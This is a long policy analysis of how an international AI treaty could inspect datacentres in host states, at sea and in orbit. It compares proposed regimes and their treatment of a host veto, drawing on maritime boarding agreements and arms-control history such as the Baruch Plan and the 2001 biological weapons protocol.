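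There are several ways around the agreements. They cover weapons and related materials, so an ordinary AI training run would fall outside them, and they apply only to ships in commercial or private use. The Marshallese agreement also excludes a ship chartered without crew and registered during the charter in a state outside the agreement. A flag state can also withdraw, with a year's notice for Liberia, six months' for Panama and Mongolia, and 90 days' for Cyprus, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Cyprus* (2005). The other party can still ask to board during the notice period.

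It is hard to tell how well the arrangement works. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) records early criticism that the initiative's effect was difficult to measure. In 2011, for example, Belize gave the US Navy permission to board the *Light*, a Belize-flagged ship suspected of carrying North Korean missile parts to Myanmar. The crew refused to admit the boarding party, but the ship turned back to North Korea with the Navy following it. Belize's consent probably helped to stop the delivery, even though nobody inspected the ship.

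There is also a multilateral version in the 2005 maritime protocols, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee describes as covering trafficking in such weapons on ships and fixed platforms. Under the ship protocol, a member can declare that a failure to reply within four hours counts as permission to board. An AI treaty could offer members the same option or make the rule compulsory.

### Could silence count as consent on land?

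States could agree to deemed consent for datacentres on land, since they can consent in advance to anything they could otherwise refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats silence as acceptance of a proposed inspector. But the governments that signed the boarding agreements were much more careful about their own territory. Panama and the United States each promised not to perform official functions on the other's territory that are reserved to the other's government. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005), officials of one country may help search ships "or other facilities" on the other's territory only if the other asks.

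The physical difference is just as important. A warship can reach a freighter on the high seas without crossing the flag state's border. If H left a request to inspect the campus unanswered for four hours, the inspectors would gain a legal right to enter, but they would still have to cross H's border to use it.

Deemed consent could still be useful. It would set a deadline after which delay became a breach, so H couldn't keep a request "under consideration" for weeks. If H also wrote the rule into its own law, the operator could admit inspectors or send out meter readings and customer records without waiting for a ministry, and O could order its company to do so. H would then have to intervene openly to stop the inspection.

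A limit of two or four hours for answering an inspection request would probably be too short. A flag state has little at stake in one freighter, but the host state might need to consult its army and a foreign customer before answering, so a day or two seems more realistic. The larger weakness is that the host state could refuse within the limit. Deemed consent, which treats silence as agreement, stops a government from blocking an inspection by delaying or evading, but a treaty would need separate limits on refusal to deal with a government determined to say no.

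Another idea from the maritime agreements might transfer better. Under a "shiprider" programme, an official of one country travels on the other's patrol vessel and can authorise action on the spot. The United States and Liberia have made a new agreement of this kind against illegal fishing, drug trafficking and piracy, according to allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement*. H could similarly station an official with the inspectorate and give that official authority to open the campus. H could still recall the official, but other governments would notice.

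### On a satellite

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that has a satellite on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it, although no state can claim sovereignty over an orbit. Only a launching state can register a satellite. The term includes any state that launches the satellite, arranges the launch, or whose territory or facility is used for it. If several states qualify, they decide which one registers the satellite, so a company may have some choice of registry.

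Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets member states inspect each other's stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable notice. This right does not cover satellites, so the registry state can refuse an inspection of a datacentre in orbit. A datacentre on the Moon would thus be legally easier to visit than one 500 km above the Earth.

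Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires the appropriate state to authorise and continually supervise a private company's activities in space. That state therefore can't plausibly claim to have no authority over what the company's orbital datacentre does. An AI treaty could build on this by requiring the state to pass on the information it collects.

Physically inspecting a datacentre in orbit would be impractical, because opening a server there would require a specialised spacecraft. Inspectors would instead have to count the chips at the factory or launch site, and would need the consent of the state where it is located. The count would be unusually reliable after launch, because removing a chip from a satellite is almost impossible without another mission.

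Outsiders can also estimate a satellite's maximum computing power from its size. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1.36 kW per square metre. If solar panels convert a quarter of that to electricity, a 200 MW datacentre needs nearly 600,000 square metres of them, equal to a square about 770 metres on each side. It would be easily visible through telescopes on the ground. An operator could instead divide the load among 2,000 satellites of 100 kW each, but would then need very fast links between them to train one model. To allow such links, Google's study for Suncatcher arranges 81 satellites within a one-kilometre radius. Observers could track such formations but could not see what the chips were computing.

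### How hard it would be to escape

A secret training run could do without a fast communication cable. A datacentre that answers users needs a fast connection, but one that only trains models can load its data in port and send out the finished model over a slower link. Even the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would take less than two days to send at 100 megabits a second.

Power is a much greater obstacle. A ship generating 200 MW for 90 days with ordinary marine engines would burn roughly 80,000 tonnes of fuel, about the cargo of a medium-sized oil tanker. It would have to refuel at sea, probably in view of satellites, or come into port. If it instead drew power from a wind farm or a cable from the shore, it would again depend on a coastal state.

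A ship that enters a port comes under the port state's territorial jurisdiction. In 1999 Indian officials searched the North Korean freighter *Ku Wol San* in an Indian port and confiscated undeclared missile equipment, according to Ahlström. If port states joined an AI treaty, they could let inspectors board a visiting datacentre ship even if its flag state hadn't joined, provided it was a commercial vessel.

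A datacentre at sea would also depend on land or a supply ship for repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a 90-day run on 100,000 chips would have more than 4,000. Software can recover from many of these, and Microsoft found that its sealed servers off Orkney failed less often than similar ones on land. But in orbit, where radiation causes additional faults, an operator has to include spare chips in the original launch or accept having fewer working chips over time.

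Launch cost is currently the main limit on orbital datacentres. SpaceX is aiming for 100 kW of computing per tonne of satellite. Even at that figure, a 200 MW datacentre would weigh 2,000 tonnes, almost five times the weight of the International Space Station, and need about 20 flights of a rocket that could lift 100 tonnes. The United States and China carry out most of the world's launches, so their governments could make inspection a condition of launch, though they could also exempt their own companies.

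States can watch a ship or satellite from outside without its government's consent. For example, a patrol vessel may sail near a datacentre ship on the high seas and measure its heat. Baker and colleagues consider national intelligence a possible layer of verification. They say a state can carry it out alone, but that it is more adversarial and its evidence is hard for third parties to check.

The company's home state may have the most direct influence. In October 2003 American and British intelligence learned that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship under the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The German government asked the owner to divert the ship to an Italian port, where officials removed the parts, so nobody had to board it on the high seas. O could give similar instructions to a company with a datacentre at sea or in orbit, and S could refuse to supply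 the company with more chips. A company would be much harder to stop if its home government supported the prohibited work and it already had its chips.

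## Proposed AI inspection regimes and the case for and against a host veto

Researchers have published several designs for an international AI regime, which differ greatly in what would happen to a host state that refused inspection. Some would cut the state off from trade or chips, one would allow military action in extreme cases, and one does not yet specify a response. Past negotiations over atomic energy and biological weapons offer some evidence on the more general question of whether host states should have a veto at all.

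### Automatic triggers

In June 2026 Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, a group working with Uppsala University, proposed a way to start inspections without one government having to accuse another. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, starts from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. The parties to bilateral treaties nearly always inspected each other. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in about 47 per cent of cases, roughly ten times the bilateral rate. These inspectors relied on remote monitoring far more than states' own inspectors did.

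The group therefore proposes a new organisation with a global monitoring network that would collect power-grid data, chip-export records, cloud-use patterns and any telemetry operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when something looked wrong. A large enough anomaly in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

Suppose the campus in H drew 200 MW more than its declared halls could use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, a government would have to accuse H before a challenge inspection could begin. The discrepancy would be enough to start an inspection under the Uppsala design, so governments friendly to H could not prevent one by staying silent. But H controls its grid data and could withhold it. The treaty would need to count missing data as an anomaly, or rely more on export records, which come from S.

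False alarms could also be a problem. If the network checked 1,000 datacentres every month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each time, it would cause 120 unnecessary inspections a year. Governments would probably press for a higher threshold for inspections, which would miss more real violations.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave it to later work to calibrate the triggers and set the terms of access. Their design has no rule for a host that turns inspectors away, a state outside the treaty or a datacentre with a foreign owner. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful patron. This may explain why nobody requested one in Syria, which Russia protected, but no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested one anywhere, so patronage cannot be the whole explanation.

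### Certifying states instead of datacentres

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose leaving most inspections to national regulators. An International AI Organization would certify that a state's laws met minimum standards and that its regulators enforced them. The standards might require a licence for any datacentre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The operator would have to account for its chips, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who trained the most advanced models. The organisation would monitor companies directly only at the request of the state with jurisdiction over them.

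H could therefore keep international inspectors out of the campus without breaking any rule. But if it did not show that its own regulators were doing their job, it could lose its certificate. Certified states would then refuse to import products that relied on AI from H, and could stop selling it chips. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring states to write these restrictions into their own laws to keep their certificates. The penalties would then apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. Similarly, a country can ban airlines from states whose aviation safety regulators fall below international standards.

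The import ban would also affect the foreign companies at the campus. If the developer from D trained a model there, it could not legally sell products based on that model in certified states, so it would have a strong reason to move elsewhere or press H to cooperate. But it is difficult to prove where someone trained a model, and a government that wanted a model for its own use would not need export customers. The scheme also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so H could put a prohibited training run under its defence ministry.

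It is not entirely clear who would regulate a foreign-owned campus, because H and O both have some jurisdiction over the company. The scheme could let the international organisation or a leading AI state monitor individual companies abroad as a condition of trade. Trager and colleagues warn that this would be controversial and might make certification less attractive.

National inspection limits how many foreigners learn how the best models work, but H's regulator might be reluctant to report a violation that H's government had approved. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency to a company that inspects lifts. If the owner of the house had done the inspection, Blix said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility".

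### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Belfield (2024) develops a version of this idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposing an International AI Agency that would coordinate and monitor national regulation and try out datacentre inspections in the last of five phases. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to any state without a certified regulatory regime.

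If H refused inspection under this plan, it would presumably lose its certificate and then its chip imports. A single supplier state has similar leverage, but H would find it harder to get an exemption from a group of suppliers than from one friendly government. Belfield expects chips to be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The plan's main weakness is that H could keep using the chips it already had.

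How much access inspectors would get under an "IAEA for AI" depends on which of the IAEA's agreements it followed. It could follow the comprehensive safeguards agreements, which let a state delay a special inspection, or the stricter Additional Protocol, though even that does not let inspectors force their way in.

### A draft treaty that allows force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anybody built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by the institute's researchers, would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

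Their draft explicitly requires "the nation in which the site is present" to give access within 24 hours after the treaty's Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection. H would therefore have to give access to a campus owned by a company from O. The commentary on the draft's research ban considers a more complicated case, in which a company in one country employs somebody in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state would have to stop the part that happened within its jurisdiction.

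A member could still block an inspection in two ways. The Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so either could protect a friendly host. The inspected state must also approve the individual inspectors, and the article on inspections does not specify what happens if the state approves none.

The institute's researchers also helped with a more multilateral version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's 15-member council could order an inspection by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so eight votes would be enough even if China and the United States objected. This version keeps the inspected state's right to approve inspectors.

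If H refused entry, another member could complain under the draft's procedure for disputes. H would have five days to explain itself, after which the Council could call for sanctions or require H to give up hardware. The draft also authorises "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizure of chips and air strikes. These require credible evidence that somebody is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. It is not clear that a refusal alone would meet that standard.

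States outside the treaty would face the same threat of force, and members would deny them AI chips. Force would be hard to justify legally, because the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members could promise not to retaliate against each other's strikes, but they could not give up H's rights on its behalf. Inspectors also knew less after the attacks on Iran than they did before.

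Scher and colleagues mention that states could make a treaty easier to enforce by placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. The host's control over the site would then help the regime, provided that the host put the treaty ahead of the owner's interests.

The proposals would treat the campus in H as follows:

| Proposal | If H is a member and refuses | If H is not a member | If a foreign company owns the campus |
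|---|---|---|---|
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | No rule yet | No rule yet | No rule yet |
| Trager and colleagues | H may lose its certificate if it cannot show that its regulators enforce the standards | H loses trade in AI products, and possibly chips | The state with jurisdiction regulates it, which could mean H or O |
| Belfield | H presumably loses its certificate and chip imports | H cannot import advanced chips | Both territory and company headquarters can be grounds for national regulation |
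| Scher and colleagues | Sanctions or loss of hardware, with force if there is evidence of dangerous development | H gets no AI chips and faces the same threat of force | H owes access |

### Where governments stand

Governments are still far from agreeing on any of this. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on them to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Governments would have to choose what that oversight involves, which could be anything from reading companies' reports to counting chips in a datacentre. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in 2025, but neither can carry out inspections.

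The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have both given reason for caution. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and generally supports a larger role for the UN, but it also emphasises respect for national sovereignty in its proposals, which a host could cite against compulsory inspection.

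Martin and Kelly think the two countries' interests are closer than this suggests. Their article *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that limits on development and deployment can be verified and independently audited.

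Even if they are right about the United States and China, a host state's interests may differ. H earns money from the campus and may have no hope of leading in AI, so it gains less from restraint unless it also fears the technology or other members compensate it. A US-China agreement would therefore not automatically open datacentres in third countries to inspection, though the two governments could put a great deal of pressure on the host states.

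Harack and colleagues argue that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. Weak inspection rights might therefore discourage some governments from joining, just as strong ones discourage others. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) concluded that it was too soon to tell whether a regime based on verification would be more feasible than one based on non-proliferation or an international monopoly.

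### The argument for inspection without a veto

Supporters of inspection without a veto can argue that large AI projects can move to any state with chips and power, so the host that is hardest to inspect limits how well a regime works. They can add that a host with something to hide will use any veto it has, so a treaty that gives hosts a veto will fail where inspection is most needed. Each step of this argument is open to challenge.

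Large AI projects can move abroad because training doesn't need to be close to users and developers can rent chips in other countries. Scher and colleagues also expect competitors elsewhere to catch up if only the leading states stop. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that an American–Chinese agreement without wider enforcement might last a couple of years.

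The objection is that few places can host such work unseen. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need 5 GW of power, as much as a city of a million people. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that datacentres and their power sources are visible. If only a handful of states could host a prohibited run, negotiators could concentrate on getting those states to agree.

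Whether this objection succeeds depends largely on where the treaty sets its limit. An H100-class chip running at 40 per cent of its peak for 90 days performs about 3 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 operations, which Belfield describes as a common threshold for extra regulation, would need about 32,000 chips and 64 MW, and most countries would struggle to hide a datacentre that large. But a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 would need only about 320 chips and 0.6 MW, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building almost anywhere.

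Better algorithms weaken the objection further over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could do with about 1,200 chips what once took 32,000. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. If the research restrictions failed, access to small sites would become increasingly important.

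A single host that refuses inspection could weaken a regime more than small improvements everywhere else would strengthen it. As an invented example, suppose 20 states have enough chips for a prohibited training run, and inspection makes each of them 99 per cent likely to comply for the next ten years. If their decisions are independent, there is about an 82 per cent chance that none will cheat. If one state closes its sites to inspectors and its chance of complying falls to 80 per cent, the overall chance falls to 66 per cent.

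However, outside evidence can partly replace entry. Satellites can detect new buildings and waste heat, suppliers can report how many chips they delivered, and employees can speak to inspectors abroad. None of this requires H to admit inspectors. This evidence is much better for detecting a large undeclared datacentre than for showing what a declared one has computed. Scher and colleagues think inspectors will need physical access to the chips at first, because remote methods are immature and a determined owner could probably defeat them.

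People also disagree about how much harm one violation would do. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence "even once", so one closed host could defeat the purpose of their treaty. A treaty meant to slow the spread of AI-assisted cyberattacks could still be useful despite some violations. Someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks could reasonably accept a few closed hosts in return for wider membership.

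One argument against a host veto is that states with something to hide will use it, and North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993 fits this argument well. But a refusal does not prove guilt, because innocent states also restrict inspectors, as Brazil did to protect its centrifuge design.

This objection is more convincing as a reason not to punish every refusal than as a reason to allow a veto. If inspectors can't enter, they can't distinguish an innocent host from a guilty one. Managed access can address many of the innocent reasons for refusing. Removing the veto might not catch the most capable violators, since some would admit inspectors and deceive them, as Israel did at Dimona.

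The argument is strong for a treaty that sets a low computing limit or cannot tolerate a single violation. It is weaker for a treaty that covers only the largest training runs, because outsiders could detect most sites capable of them. It also supports removing only the legal veto. H would still control the road to the campus, so the treaty would need consequences that did not depend on H's cooperation.

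### The argument for keeping a veto

Defenders of a veto argue that, because states choose whether to join a treaty, many will stay out if they must admit foreign inspectors whenever an international body demands it. They consider a weaker regime with many members better than a strict one with few, because inspectors in the weaker regime would at least see most of the world's datacentres.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence against the claim that states will not join without a veto. All 193 members have accepted, at least on paper, challenge inspections that the inspected state cannot lawfully stop on its own. Nearly all of the 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force are also members of the Convention, so they have accepted both sets of inspection duties. However, states may have accepted challenge inspections partly because they expected them to be rare, and nobody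 knows how many would have joined if inspectors had been arriving every month.

The case for wide membership is stronger for AI. On Epoch AI's figures, a strict treaty between only the United States and China would cover about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute if both opened all their domestic sites. A developer that wanted to avoid inspection would move to the other 18 per cent, so bringing in the Gulf states and other hosts would be worth some loss of strictness.

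Still, a treaty can sometimes be strict without losing members. Trager et al. and Belfield would give states access to markets or chips in return for accepting oversight. Trager et al. also cite research which found that treaties with trade provisions were more likely to achieve their aims. A host that wants Nvidia's next chips might accept inspection rather than lose access to them. This depends on suppliers acting together, and Chinese chips could eventually give reluctant hosts an alternative.

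*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a possible compromise in which the United States and China first agree on inspections between themselves and then bring in other states. It also suggests that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but cannot easily join treaties, could accept inspection through a separate arrangement. Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could open a datacentre to inspectors in a state that did not want to join the main treaty.

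### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, proposed to put atomic energy under international control. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, asked the UN Atomic Energy Commission to create an authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs only after this system was working. Baruch also demanded guaranteed punishment for violators, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

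The Soviet Union replied five days later with a plan to ban and destroy atomic weapons first. It also refused to give up its veto in the Security Council. On 30 December the Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishment, so his plan's failure may not show that powerful states will refuse to join an inspection regime without a veto. The Soviet Union was more flexible about inspection itself. In June 1947 it proposed an international commission that would periodically inspect atomic plants, which the Americans considered far too weak. The proposal still suggests that a state may accept some inspectors while refusing to let a hostile majority decide how to respond to what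 they find.

The Soviet government had other reasons to reject the plan. The United States would have kept its bombs while inspectors learned the location of Soviet mines and factories, and Stalin was already trying to build a bomb. The Soviet government might therefore have rejected the plan even with a milder rule on the veto.

Later treaties, unlike the Baruch Plan, separated entry from punishment. A state cannot veto a chemical challenge inspection, but the Security Council's permanent members can still veto sanctions afterwards. Nearly every country accepted this arrangement, and an AI treaty could copy it. Inspectors would then have a right to enter the campus in H, and China and the United States would keep their veto over sanctions. The drawback is that H might face few consequences for breaking the rule if it had an ally among the permanent members.

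If the United States and China asked for inspections of other hosts' datacentres before opening their own, those hosts could make much the same objection that the Soviet Union made to Baruch's timetable in 1946.

### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. The Convention had many members but required little of them, and for two decades it failed to restrain one of the states that mattered most. Its defenders can fairly reply that it still helped make biological weapons unacceptable and that many other members have probably complied.

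From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to add inspections. By 2001, the chairman's draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept occasional routine visits, and admit investigators after a serious accusation. Negotiators had softened the draft considerably to reassure reluctant governments. For example, the host would largely have decided how much visitors saw on routine visits.

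On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that it would not improve confidence in compliance and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. The negotiations needed consensus, so they collapsed. Several American allies had argued that an imperfect protocol would be better than none.

Giving hosts more control made the inspections less likely to catch a violator, and the United States then cited their weakness as a reason to reject them. This casts doubt on the view that a weaker treaty attracts more members, although the United States also considered even these limited visits too intrusive. If an AI treaty let H choose which halls inspectors saw, some governments might decide that it wasn't worth exposing their own datacentres in return.

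Industry's attitude probably mattered too. American chemical companies had helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported it, whereas American drug companies strongly opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a microbe or a process that a visitor could learn about from a small sample. AI developers face a similar risk, because someone could copy a model's weights onto a storage drive. Their support may depend on whether inspectors can check the chips without accessing the weights.

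### What the test-ban talks left out

Negotiators can also drop the activity that needs inspection and agree on the rest. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check for secret underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. According to War on the Rocks, seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections could be used for spying as well as reassurance. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty was acceptable.

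The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which states could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and many states joined it. But the United States and the Soviet Union later carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

An AI treaty could make the same compromise by limiting only what outsiders can see, such as the number of gigawatt campuses or the sale of new chips. H would have no inspection to refuse. Such a treaty might be worth having, and governments could probably agree on it sooner. But developers could keep training more capable models inside the existing buildings, just as weapons designers continued their work underground.
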